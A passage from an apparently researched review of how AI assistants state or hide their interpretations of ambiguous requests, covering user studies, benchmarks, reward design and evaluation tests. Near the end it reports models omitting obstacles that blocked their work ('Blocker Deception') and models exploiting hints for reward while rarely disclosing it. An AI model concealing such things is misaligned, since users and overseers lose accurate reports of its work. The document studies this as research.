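Naming the rejected alternative is also untested on its own. DIY's menus let users change which part of the database a word refers to, but they came with several other features. Naming the alternative should matter most to users who might think a word like "median" is just a technicality. It may also help experts by giving them two terms to compare with what they had in mind, but this is a guess.

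### Making a correction easy

Kazemitabaar and colleagues compared editable assumptions with fixed ones and found no clear difference in how often people overlooked problems. Some participants did say their attitude changed. One said that with the fixed list they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical", but that being able to edit the assumptions led them to question the list.

The gap between SQLucid and DIY is larger. Both explain a query step by step, but only SQLucid lets users rewrite a step freely. A plain-text version of SQLucid, without highlighting or intermediate results, kept most of the advantage over DIY, so those features can't explain much of it. Free editing is a plausible cause, though the two tools' explanations also differed, and only eight people used the plain-text version.

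Even when an assumption is easy to edit, people may leave it uncorrected if the edit would undo their other work. In the tools built by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, changing an early assumption erased any changes the user had made further down, and some people avoided useful corrections for this reason. One worried about having to reread everything after each small change. A chat assistant creates the same problem if it rewrites a long report because the user corrected one date. It could instead change only the affected parts and list them.

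Taking part in the process may also make people check less. One Stepwise user felt less need to check the outcome after inspecting every step. Zheng and colleagues similarly found that people who had answered the assistant's questions named 23 percent of the mistakes in parts of the answer that a question had covered, compared with 37 percent elsewhere.

### What the user needs to know

People can object to a wrong assumption only if they know which one is right. Zheng and colleagues tested something close to this in a pilot study with 21 people, each of whom saw one answer that broke a stated requirement and another that contradicted a source. Six people found the broken requirement and one found the factual error. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that people are better at checking an answer against what they asked for than against the facts. Still, 15 people missed the broken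 requirement, even though they had been given the requirement in writing.

Technical skill seemed to make little difference with SQLucid. People who had never used SQL completed 5.4 tasks correctly on average, and experts completed 5.9. The difference wasn't statistically significant, although there were only five experts. Because the steps were in plain words, people mainly needed to know what the task required, and everyone had written instructions for that.

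*The Decision to Verify* (2026) examined people who used a chatbot to look up information. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, those who rated themselves as more familiar with the topic were less likely to end up with the right one, as were those who trusted the chatbot more. The study concerns wrong facts, so its findings may not apply to wrong assumptions about what a user meant. A person can be mistaken about a topic and still be sure whether they meant Georgia the country or Georgia the US state.

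## Whether models notice that they are assuming something

Users can object only to assumptions they can see, and an assistant is unlikely to mention one that the model did not notice. Models detect ambiguity more often when asked to look for it than when simply asked a question. Newer models are more likely than older ones to point out ambiguity unprompted, but they don't do so reliably.

### Judging a question and answering it

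*Knowing but Not Showing*, by Jinyan Su and Claire Cardie of Cornell University, tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them labelled ambiguous by annotators. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, two Claude 3.5 models and two from the Qwen2.5 family, and were already old when the paper appeared in May 2026. Each model did two separate tasks. In one, it answered the question. In the other, it read a definition of ambiguity, judged whether the question was ambiguous, and listed the possible readings if it was.

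The models seemed fairly good at recognizing ambiguity when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous. GPT-4o correctly identified 80 percent of the ambiguous questions, and eight others identified between 55 and 76 percent, though GPT-4 identified only 15 percent. But when the task was to answer, no model asked for clarification on more than 5 percent of the ambiguous questions, and GPT-4o did so on 0.5 percent.

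Su and Cardie conclude that models often detect that a question is ambiguous but don't show it. The evidence for detection is weaker than this suggests, because GPT-4o also called 62 percent of the unambiguous questions ambiguous, and 65 percent of the questions that annotators had rewritten to have only one meaning. The ten models scored between 51 and 62 percent when ambiguous and unambiguous questions were weighted equally, and random guessing would score 50 percent.

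The labels may be partly at fault. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) checked AmbigQA questions by hand in *What Is a Clarification?* and found that some labelled ambiguous have only one answer as worded. One is about the latest version of the iPhone's software, and the annotators had created several "readings" by adding different years. Other questions lacked a valid reading.

The evidence that models rarely ask for clarification is much firmer. The few clarifying questions they asked didn't always come when users needed them. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most, but it sought clarification on 5.4 percent of the unambiguous questions and only 4.9 percent of the ambiguous ones.

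The paper's estimate that 80 to 95 percent of responses are plain answers is probably too low for most of the models. According to the AI judge that sorted the responses, GPT-4.1 answered 99.5 percent of the ambiguous questions, never refused, and asked for clarification 0.3 percent of the time. At least 99.2 percent of its responses should therefore count as plain answers, but the judge labeled only 91.7 percent that way.

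Some answers make the model's interpretation clear without stating it separately. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* includes three models' replies to the question of who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a story with several film and television versions. None of the models asked a clarifying question, but each indicated which version or versions its answer covered. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors in four versions, Claude Haiku 4.5 covered the 1947 film and the 1994 remake, and GPT-5.4-mini named only Edmund Gwenn but put "1947" after the title.

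### What retrieved documents do

Su and Cardie repeated both tasks with relevant Wikipedia passages in the prompt. Average accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 46 to 55 percent. On the same questions, eight of the ten models asked for clarification less often than before and none asked more often. The highest rate with the passages was 2.4 percent.

When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, six of the ten models also recognized fewer of the ambiguous ones. GPT-4o recognized 62 percent of them, down from 80 percent, though it also mislabeled fewer clear questions as ambiguous. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages signal that the question has an answer, when they ought to help the model see that it has several. Many assistants now search the web before they reply. A search could turn up the second Georgia, but these results suggest that it may also make the model less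 likely to ask which Georgia the user meant.

The models' explanations attributed ambiguity to two things sharing a name more often than people's did, and to scope less often. For example, "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" is ambiguous in scope because the answer could be a continent or a single battle.

### Signals inside the network

*Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) looked for signs of ambiguity in models' internal activity instead of their replies. It trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on this activity to tell ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones. Probes that used a small number of neurons did nearly as well as probes that used all of them, even on a set of questions that the models always answered directly.

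Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *FinInteract*, used probes on ambiguous questions about company accounts. Some questions left unclear which part of the company they were about, and others left unclear which financial measure. A probe identified the type of ambiguity correctly 80 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for always guessing the more common type.

A probe can show that a model contains a signal of ambiguity, but not that the signal affects what the model writes. Developers might still be able to use the signal in training.

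### What newer models volunteer

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) asked models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 to write code that predicts, for example, whether someone will report a child to a welfare hotline again within six months. The past records include children whose families had received an investigation and services, which may have lowered their risk. A prediction of "risk" could therefore mean the risk under past practice or the risk if nobody steps in. A hotline worker deciding whether to investigate needs to know the latter.

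When the prompt gave no hint of this problem, six models tested in August 2026 mentioned it in 17 percent of their child-welfare responses. Five newer models, tested in September, did so in 80 percent. On a similar task about healthcare costs, the share rose from 4 to 42 percent.

The newer models often mentioned the problem without fixing it. In 57 percent of their child-welfare responses (86 of 150), the text acknowledged the problem but the code still predicted risk under past practice. Of these 86 responses, 63 explicitly warned the user that the code didn't estimate the risk without intervention. One response to a third task, about job training, included the warning "It does not estimate earnings without training". Stating the interpretation this way is useful because it tells the user which reading of the request the code doesn't address.

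The models stated a subtler assumption much less often. One prompt told them to use only the records of people who had received no intervention. That works only if those people are otherwise comparable to everyone else with the same recorded details. The older models named this or another necessary assumption in 2.4 percent of the responses that used a suitable method, and the newer ones in 21.1 percent. How often an assistant states its assumptions also depends heavily on which current model runs it. On the child-welfare task, Claude Opus 5.5 named a necessary assumption in 29 of 30 responses, while the other four new models together did so in 25 of 120.

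Ordinary programming involves many more unreported choices. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) examined 180 pieces of AI-written code and found two to five unstated assumptions behind each, with an average of 3.8, about things like data formats and error handling. Some of these would make no difference to the user, so the count doesn't measure how often the AI misread a request.

People also miss second interpretations. Wang and colleagues showed five annotators a financial question and a passage from a company's filing, and asked which answer they would record as correct. The annotators reported noticing a second defensible answer less than 8 percent of the time.

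No model in that study ever raised the choice between a company's total revenue and its revenue from only those sales recorded at a single moment, which excludes sales recorded over time. General Electric's total revenue was $67.95 billion, but the narrower figure was $26.79 billion. The finding is based on nine questions, and two human testers with financial training never raised the choice either. Few people who ask for General Electric's revenue could want the smaller figure, so the omission probably does little harm here.

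### Research agents with incomplete questions

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, by Yi Wen, Xiangjue Dong and colleagues, tested how deep research agents handle questions with missing details. To learn which details people leave out, they had three junior researchers use such an agent for two weeks and reword any question whose answer disappointed them. In 176 cases, the final wording added information. The original question lacked a limit on scope, such as a place or period, in 45 percent of these cases, a precise technical term in 37 percent, and a preference about the answer in 33 percent.

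Wen and colleagues then had a model remove the same kinds of detail from questions in three benchmarks, and they checked the results by hand. When they applied the same method to the junior researchers' final questions, GPT-4o could tell the artificial versions from the researchers' own first attempts only 54 to 58 percent of the time, so the artificial versions seem fairly realistic.

Three agents answered the complete and incomplete questions: DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, which are fairly small models trained for this work, and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's search tools. GPT-5.4 mini classified each response as Ask, Assume or Unaware. Its labels closely matched human labels on a sample of 192 (a kappa of 0.92, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The table shows the results for questions with every removable detail taken out.

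| Agent | Benchmark | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| DR Tulu | ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Tongyi | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
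| Tongyi | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| Tongyi | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

Including the questions with only one kind of detail missing, Unaware was the most common class in 34 of the 36 combinations of agent, benchmark and missing detail. Even the Assume figures may overstate what users learn, because the sorting used the agent's recorded reasoning as well as its report. An agent that noted an assumption while working but left it out of the report could still count as having stated it. The results also don't include how often agents state assumptions when the question is complete, so some of the statements may be habit.

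On all three benchmarks, all three agents overlooked a missing limit on scope more often than they overlooked a vague term. This fits Su and Cardie's finding that models seldom explain ambiguity in terms of scope. Pu and colleagues had found nearly the reverse with task agents, where deleting information could make a gap easier to recognize than vague wording did. The results may differ because an instruction without its file name is obviously incomplete, while a medical question without the words "after surgery" is still a complete question about more patients.

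### Good citations for the wrong question

An AI judge scored each report against the needs expressed in the complete question. Removing all the details from the question lowered scores by 60 to 65 percent on ResearchQA and by 26 to 53 percent on the other two benchmarks. Much of this drop was unavoidable, since no agent can recover a detail that only the user knows. The scores measure how well the reports met the user's needs, not how sensibly the agents handled the question they received.

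The citations held up much better. Among the sources DR Tulu cited, the share that supported the claim beside them was 50.5 percent for complete questions and 50.9 percent for the most incomplete ones. For GPT-5.4, the share went from 70.9 to 68.8 percent, a change small enough to be chance. (Tongyi's reports don't include explicit citations.)

One question asked about inhaling tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, to treat bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question left out the operation, DR Tulu's report was mostly about people coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Checking the citations wouldn't expose the problem, because a study of people coughing up blood can fully support what the report says about them.

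Wang and colleagues found the same thing with company accounts. They gave GPT-4o passages that contained two correct figures, such as Meta's operating income for the whole company ($46.75 billion) and for its main group of apps ($62.87 billion). GPT-4o gave the figure the user wanted 12 percent of the time and the other one 37 percent of the time. When the researchers specified which figure they meant, it answered correctly 93 percent of the time.

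More searching didn't fill the gaps in the research questions either. When the questions had less detail, the agents took fewer search terms from them and used more terms that hadn't appeared in the question, earlier searches or the documents they had found. When all the details were missing, the agents also retrieved more new documents, but they didn't use more terms from those documents in later searches.

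### Why stated assumptions went with worse reports

Wen and colleagues also compared how much quality reports lost when agents stated an assumption (Assume) and when they showed no awareness of a gap (Unaware). They tested four conditions: missing scope, vague terms, missing preferences, and all of these together. Assume reports lost more quality in three of the four. Someone who wants assistants to answer without stating their assumptions could cite this as proof that stating them makes answers worse.

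It isn't proof, because the agents themselves determined which reports had a stated assumption. They may have noticed mostly the gaps that were hardest to fill. Suppose that 100 questions have a mild gap, which lowers a report's score by 10 points, and another 100 have a severe gap, which lowers it by 50. An agent states an assumption for 10 of the mild cases and 50 of the severe ones, and the statement has no effect on the report. The average losses are then:

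With a stated assumption: (10 × 10 + 50 × 50) / 60 = 43 points

Without one: (90 × 10 + 50 × 50) / 140 = 24 points

The reports with stated assumptions look far worse even though the statements had no effect. They would still look worse if stating the assumption helped. If it cut the loss in severe cases from 50 points to 40, the average loss with a stated assumption would be 35 points, still well above 24.

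Wen and colleagues offer much the same explanation, and add that an agent that recognizes a serious gap may do better to ask. But their results can't rule out some real harm. In one question, they replaced the name of a worm-trapping fungus with "a fungus". The agent stated in its report that it took the question to cover two kinds of fungal structure, one of them in mushrooms, and the report's score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. An agent that had assumed a worm-trapping fungus without saying so might have spent more of the report on what the user wanted.

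The study also had no user who could read a stated assumption and correct it, for example by replying "no, after tonsil surgery", so stating an assumption could never raise a score. Agents that asked questions got no answers either.

To test fairly whether stating an assumption changes the quality of the report, researchers could give one agent the same incomplete questions many times and, in a randomly chosen half of the runs, tell it to write down its assumptions before starting. They would need to include every run in the comparison, even those in which the agent ignored the instruction, because leaving those out would bring back the selection problem.

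Testing whether stating the assumption helps users would take an experiment like the one outlined for the trading-volume question, in which only some people see the statement. Participants would also need to be able to ask for changes, and the researchers would score the final report.

### Readings the model doesn't know

All of these tests treat ambiguity as a property of the question. Tang and colleagues argued in October 2026 that it also depends on the model. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model has a choice to make only if it knows both films.

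They define a question's world ambiguity as the number of correct answers it allows, and its model ambiguity as the number of those answers a particular model knows. To measure model ambiguity, they asked the model each fully specified version of a question ten times and counted the answer as known if at least nine replies were correct. Larger models knew more of the answers, but even the strongest model knew substantially fewer than the dataset listed.

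Tang and colleagues also propose a way to estimate these answers without a ready-made list:

1. The model lists every plausible answer to the question, six times over.
2. For each answer, it writes a more specific question that should have only that answer.
3. It answers each specific question ten times.
4. The method keeps the original answer if at least six of the ten replies match it.

On 54 percent of 100 carefully corrected questions, this approach recovered exactly the set of answers that GPT-5.4-mini knew. Asking the model once for all plausible answers did so on 28 percent. With the stronger GPT-5.5, the figure was 35 percent for both approaches. Neither approach can find an interpretation that the model doesn't know.

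In their view, a model should decline if it knows no answer, answer if it knows one, and ask if it knows more than one. This is sensible given what the model knows, but it can leave the user uninformed. If someone who grew up with the 1967 cartoon puts the question to a model that knows only the 2016 film, the model will answer "Scarlett Johansson" without hinting at another film. A model that knew both would have asked, so the less knowledgeable model appears more certain.

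The rule also misses a case that Tang and colleagues acknowledge. A model may have learned that the cartoon exists but not who was in it. By their count the model has only one answer, so it should give only Johansson's name, although it could have told the user that there was an earlier film.

Either model could write "In the 2016 film, Scarlett Johansson" without knowing about the cartoon's cast, and the user could then supply the alternative. A developer could have an assistant routinely include the year, place or measure behind an answer, which would expose some misreadings that the model could not recognize. But this works only for the kinds of detail the developer thought to include. If a model treats "revenue" as having one meaning, it may routinely name the year and still not mention how the company recorded its sales.

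## How the behaviour can be trained and checked

A developer can instruct an assistant to state the year and place that every figure refers to. Getting it to state whichever assumption matters in a particular request will probably require training, and the usual training may teach assistants to leave their assumptions out.

### What a rating of one response misses

To produce ratings for training, developers usually have a person read a conversation and pick the better of two possible next responses. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that this method favours assistants that silently choose one interpretation. Suppose one response gives the average salary in the US state of Georgia and the other asks which Georgia the user means. To a rater who has the US state in mind, the first response looks complete,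 while the question seems only to delay the answer. The rater never sees the next turn, in which a user who meant the country would get a better answer. Developers also tend to settle disagreements between raters by majority vote, so a few raters who had the country in mind would be outvoted.

Ratings probably undervalue a stated interpretation in the same way. Stating it helps when a user notices that the assistant assumed the wrong Georgia, objects and gets a new figure, but all of that happens after the rating. A general preference for longer answers wouldn't correct this, because it rewards all extra words equally.

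The explanation is speculative, though it fits the finding by Shaikh and colleagues that preferred responses contained fewer questions than rejected ones. The remedy that Zhang and colleagues tested is to play the conversation forward before scoring the response:

1. A model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. A second model plays several users, one for each answer that human annotators had given, and replies to each clarifying question.
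3. Each simulated user then gets a final answer.
4. A clarifying question scores the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. The direct answer scores the share of the same users whom it would have satisfied.
5. If there is a tie, the direct answer wins.

If the annotators gave one answer for the US state of Georgia and another for the country, a direct answer about the state scores 1/2 and a good clarifying question scores 1. If the annotators all gave the same answer, both responses can score 1, and the tie trains the model not to ask.

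The researchers trained three small open models this way and tested them on AmbigQA. When the models asked a clarifying question every time, they scored 32.8, 36.5 and 33.9 out of 100 for giving each user the right answer. Versions trained with a standard reward model, which had learned from ratings of single responses, scored 28.3, 30.9 and 29.5. One of the three models scored slightly lower with the standard reward model than without this stage of training.

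Some of the gain probably didn't come from clarifying what the user meant, because asking also raised one model's score from 25.4 to 38.3 on questions that had only one answer. The simulated users knew the answers they wanted and may have given hints, even though the researchers discarded replies that contained the answer. When that model could choose whether to ask, its choices matched the human labels of ambiguity 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for random choices.

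The scoring also gives rare and common readings equal weight. If 95 percent of users mean the US state, a direct answer satisfies nearly everyone but still scores 1/2. Weighting each reading by how many users mean it would raise that score to 0.95, but a perfect clarifying question would still score 1. For the direct answer to win, the developer would also have to subtract something for the extra turn, such as 0.1.

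Zhang and colleagues didn't score stated interpretations, but a developer could do so with the same method. The simulated user would read the answer, object if it covered the wrong Georgia, and get a second answer. The result would depend heavily on how attentive the simulated user was. A language model playing someone who wants the figure for the country will probably catch "in the US state" almost every time, but RoomLine's callers corrected only 30 percent of the wrong details it mentioned in passing. If half of users mean each place, a stated interpretation satisfies all of them when every mistake is corrected, but only 65 percent (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) when users correct mistakes as often as RoomLine's callers did. Training with perfectly attentive simulated users would teach an assistant to rely on statements that real people often miss.

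### Rewarding a model for finding several readings

In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Irina Saparina and Mirella Lapata of the University of Edinburgh train a model without simulated users. They train it to analyse a request and then list up to five interpretations, each followed by its answer. A clear request should get one interpretation and one answer. In their example, a user asks a film database to "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget could apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, so the model should write two database queries and label each one.

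During training, the model writes 16 responses to each request. A program scores them, and the training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score for an ambiguous request is recall, and the score for a clear one is precision:

Recall = accepted answers found / accepted answers that exist

Precision = accepted answers found / answers the model gave

For a database request, an answer counts as found if the model's query returns the same results as an accepted query. For questions about a passage of text, the program gives partial credit for shared words.

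The film request has two accepted answers. A request for only the horror films with a $20 million budget has one. The rewards are as follows, assuming that each longer response includes as many accepted answers as it can:

| Response | Ambiguous request | Clear request |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two answers | 1 | 1/2 |
| Five answers | 1 | 1/5 |

A model gets full marks for giving five answers to the ambiguous request, even if three of them are nonsense. Only the clear requests discourage extra answers, so the mix of requests in the training data matters a lot. Suppose a model can't tell the two kinds of request apart, and a share x of them are ambiguous. Giving one answer scores x/2 + (1 − x) on average, and giving two scores x + (1 − x)/2. Giving two therefore scores higher when more than half the requests are ambiguous.

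Abg-CoQA is a collection of questions about short passages, and about 11 percent of its training questions (741 of 6,468) were ambiguous. In Ambrosia, a collection of database requests, the share was about 30 percent. By the calculation above, a model trained on these proportions would learn to give one answer to any question it couldn't classify as ambiguous or clear. Saparina and Lapata therefore repeated the ambiguous examples until they made up three quarters of the training data. Without this step, the share of ambiguous questions for which the model found every accepted answer fell from 61 to 15.5 percent on Abg-CoQA and from 74 to 9 percent on Ambrosia.

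With the repetition, the trained model found the right answer to 91 percent of clear Abg-CoQA questions, but only 41 percent of the answers it gave were right, compared with 82 percent without the repetition. A user with a clear question would often have to read past interpretations they didn't intend.

On Ambrosia, the model, which has only 4 billion parameters, found every accepted answer for 3.8 percent of ambiguous requests before training and 74.1 percent afterwards. GPT-5.4, given the same written instructions to look for ambiguity, reached 16 percent at its highest effort setting. It got 82 percent of the clear requests right, so it could usually write the queries but missed the second interpretation. The comparison favours the small model, which was trained on examples from the same collection. But the small model also improved on another set of database requests that it hadn't trained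 on, where it found every accepted answer 49 percent of the time, up from 9 percent. A version trained to copy example responses stayed at 9 percent.

The method worked poorly on AmbigQA, where the model had to answer from memory. The model scored 13.6 out of 100, compared with 6.3 before training. A model that recognizes a second reading but doesn't know the answer to it gets no reward, so the reward doesn't distinguish failing to recognize a reading from not knowing its answer.

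The training data needs only a set of accepted answers for each request, which developers can get cheaply when several annotators answer the same question differently. Because the data doesn't include interpretations, the program doesn't check the ones the model writes, and a response that puts the right answers under the wrong interpretations would get full marks.

The researchers therefore had three annotators check 172 interpretations and their answers, taken from 60 ambiguous requests, and judge whether each interpretation supported or explained its answer. They said yes 90 percent of the time for Abg-CoQA and 92 percent for Ambrosia. That is encouraging because the interpretations earned no reward in training, though "supports" is a fairly low bar. The researchers also found vague interpretations that only reworded the request, some that stated only that the question was ambiguous, and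 queries that didn't do what their interpretations described.

Writing the interpretations made little difference to accuracy. A version of the model trained to list only answers found every accepted answer for 61.8 percent of ambiguous Abg-CoQA questions and 71.8 percent of ambiguous Ambrosia requests, almost the same as the version that labelled each answer with its interpretation. The labels mainly help the person who has to choose between the answers, but nobody tested whether people chose correctly.

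### Adapting the reward to one stated reading

An assistant that gives one answer with a short statement needs a different reward. One possibility is

Reward = w × m − u.

Here w is the share of users who meant the stated interpretation, and m is 1 if the answer is right for that interpretation and 0 if it isn't. The penalty u is 0.1 if the assistant stated an interpretation when the request was clear, and 0 otherwise. Suppose 80 percent of people who ask about salaries in Georgia mean the US state.

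| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Names the US state and gives its figure | 0.8 |
| Names the country and gives its figure | 0.2 |
| Names the US state but gives the country's figure | 0 |
| Gives the US state's figure with no statement | 0 |

Under the recall reward, all four responses would earn 1/2, because each contains one of the two accepted figures. The new reward distinguishes true labels from false ones and favours the interpretation that most people meant. Without w, the assistant could earn full marks by always choosing the easiest interpretation to answer.

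To find m, a second system would work out the answer from the stated interpretation, without seeing the original request. If its figure matched the assistant's, m would be 1. A statement such as "taking this as the average salary in Georgia" would often fail, because it doesn't specify which Georgia or which average it means.

The values of w are harder to get, since someone would have to ask a sample of users what they meant. The developer must also decide when a request counts as clear. If 99 percent of users mean the same thing, it would make sense to treat the request as clear, because giving no credit to an answer that doesn't state its interpretation would be too strict.

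### Showing a model its own answers

Some methods need no training. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Joris Baan and colleagues, May 2026) describes one in which a model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness. The model then gets a new prompt containing the question and all ten answers, and decides whether to answer, ask a clarifying question or decline.

The ten answers roughly show the model's own probabilities. If seven are about the FIFA World Cup and three are about the Rugby World Cup, the model gives the FIFA World Cup a probability of about 70 percent. Under the prompt, the model should answer if the ten mostly agree, ask if they address different interpretations, and decline if they contradict each other about the facts. One test question is who the female singer on "Gimme Shelter" is. Merry Clayton sang on the recording and Lisa Fischer sang on the tour, so a model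 that produced both names with those details should ask whether the user means the recording or the tour.

The best of the three prompts tested raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 59 to 70 percent and that of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, from 40 to 64 percent. These figures exclude questions the models declined to answer. Most of the Qwen models' gain came from declining, so the method helped them more with gaps in their knowledge than with ambiguity.

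Showing the models their own answers helped less with choosing when to ask. When Gemini saw its answers, 64 percent of the questions it asked about were ambiguous according to the annotators, compared with 54 percent of those it answered directly. With only the instructions, the gap was wider, at 77 and 53 percent. The models also sometimes invented an ambiguity to explain their mistakes. If the ten answers named several actors for one film role, a model might suppose that the film had several versions when it had only one. An assistant that used the same method to state its interpretation could name a version that doesn't exist.

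The method can't reveal an interpretation that never appears in the ten answers. Saparina and Lapata had their untrained model answer each Ambrosia request ten times, and the ten answers never included every accepted answer to an ambiguous request. Even when the answers vary, they show which interpretations the model is likely to produce, which may differ from what users mean.

Baan and colleagues also tried asking for short answers to save money. Their prompts cut the length by up to a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy, but the answers often lost phrases such as "the FIFA World Cup was in", which show the user which event the answer is about. A developer who trains an assistant to be brief could unintentionally remove such phrases.

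### Instructions in the product

A written instruction takes the least effort of any method. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) describes a related omission. In two of OpenAI's tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. It also reports that instructions added to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

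An agent that can't find this year's sales file and uses last year's has made an assumption that the user needs to know about. This resembles an unstated interpretation but is easier to handle, because the failed attempt to open the file appears in the agent's record of its work. An instruction to report obstacles therefore gives the agent something definite to look for. An agent that counts dollars without considering shares has no such failure in its record, so an instruction to state interpretations could misfire, as Shaikh and colleagues' instruction to check understanding did.

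Instructions in Codex also apply only in Codex, so a company that builds its own agent on the same model would have to write and test new instructions.

### Why a statement may not match the answer

Researchers have mostly used hints to test whether models describe their own answers accurately. They ask a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

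In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether models disclose what influenced their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Models that learned to exploit such hints for reward during further training mentioned doing so in less than 2 percent of cases. Training models on whether their final answers were right improved disclosure only modestly before the gains levelled off.

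Other experiments produced higher figures. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence 59 percent of the time, while a DeepSeek model without reasoning training did so 7 percent of the time. It also found evidence that training with reward models makes such accounts less faithful. Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions and found rates from 40 to 90 percent. The scoring method also affects the result, as three methods applied to the same responses gave overall rates almost 13 percentage points apart.

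Users usually see only the final answer, which discloses less than the reasoning. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), examined 10,506 responses in which a model had given the wrong answer suggested by a hint.

| Where the hint appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
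| In neither | 11.8% |

OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93 percent of the time but in none of its 819 answers. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in only 20 percent of responses.

These figures are approximate because Young searched for keywords such as "professor", "pattern" and "source", and long reasoning about a science question could easily contain "source" or "pattern" for other reasons. Some of the models would also have chosen the same wrong answer without a hint, so they had no influence to disclose. Still, a model could in the same way write in its reasoning that "Georgia" might mean the country, decide on the US state, and give a figure without mentioning either place. A developer who checked only the reasoning would then think that users had seen the assumption.

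Hints differ from interpretations in ways that could affect whether a model mentions them. Some of the hints offered leaked or unauthorized information, which a model might learn to keep out of its answer, whereas there is nothing improper about assuming that a question meant the US state. But Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 95 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent. If models tend to mention only influences that look suspicious, they may not mention an ordinary assumption about place or year.

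A stated interpretation is much easier to check than a model's disclosure that it used a hint. Anyone with the data can find out whether "This is the median for the US state" is true, whereas "I chose C because the professor did" is a claim about what happened inside the model. The reason for choosing an interpretation is also harder to check. If an assistant writes "taking this as the US state, since you live in Atlanta", a tester can confirm that the figure is for the US state but not that the user's location influenced the choice.

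### Before the answer or after it

A language model writes in order, with each word depending on the words before it. An interpretation such as "the median for the US state" can therefore influence which figure the model gives only if it comes before the figure. If it comes afterwards, it can only describe the figure, and the model may write whatever interpretation sounds plausible. For this reason, Saparina and Lapata's format puts each interpretation just before its answer. Each new interpretation also depends on the ones already written.

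Putting the statement at the top of the response doesn't guarantee that it will influence the answer, because many models reason at length before they write the part that users see and may already have found a figure by then. Young cites research that examined models' internal activity and found that they often settle on an answer early in their reasoning and keep writing. Another study he cites found that the reasoning text had less and less effect on the answer after the first 70 to 85 percent. For the interpretation to shape the answer, the model has to choose it before searching for data or calculating, wherever the statement later appears.

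The one advantage of writing the statement afterwards is that it can describe what the agent actually did. An agent may plan to count shares, find that the file lists only dollar amounts, and use those instead. If it wrote "counting shares" at the start and never changed it, the statement would be false. It is safer for the agent to write down its interpretation before it begins, compare it with the finished work, and correct it if necessary.

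For calculations, software can tie the stated interpretation more closely to how the answer is produced. Young describes a method that translates a question into a program and runs it to get the answer, so the written steps produce the result. A developer could generate the stated interpretation from that program. If the code multiplies each trade's price by its size and adds the results, the statement would be "counted in dollars", even if the model had started from a different interpretation. This doesn't work for requests such as improving the flow of an essay, which no short program can carry out.

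### Five ways to test an assistant

Five tests can show whether an assistant's statements are well placed, accurate and useful. The first four examine the assistant's responses, and the fifth examines what people do with them.

| Question | Published or proposed |
|---|---|
| Does the model state a reading on ambiguous requests and stay quiet on matched clear ones? | Published for lists of readings, proposed for single statements |
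| Does the answer follow the stated reading? | Published, with human judges |
| If someone edits the statement, does the answer change? | Published for written reasoning, proposed for stated readings |
| Is the stated assumption the one that most affects the answer? | Proposed, using published ways of measuring each choice's effect |
| Do people catch more planted misreadings when they see a statement? | Proposed, using published experiments with planted mistakes |

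If a developer also uses one of these tests as a training reward, the model may learn to exploit the test's weaknesses, so it is best to keep at least one test out of training.

To check whether the assistant distinguishes ambiguous requests from clear ones, the tester writes them in pairs, such as "What is the average salary in Georgia?" and "What was the median salary in the US state of Georgia in 2025?" The assistant should state its interpretation for the first and just answer the second. If it states one for 90 percent of the ambiguous requests and 85 percent of the clear ones, it is mostly acting out of habit, and the 5-point gap is a better measure of its judgment than the 90 percent. Saparina and Lapata similarly report recall on ambiguous requests and precision on clear ones.

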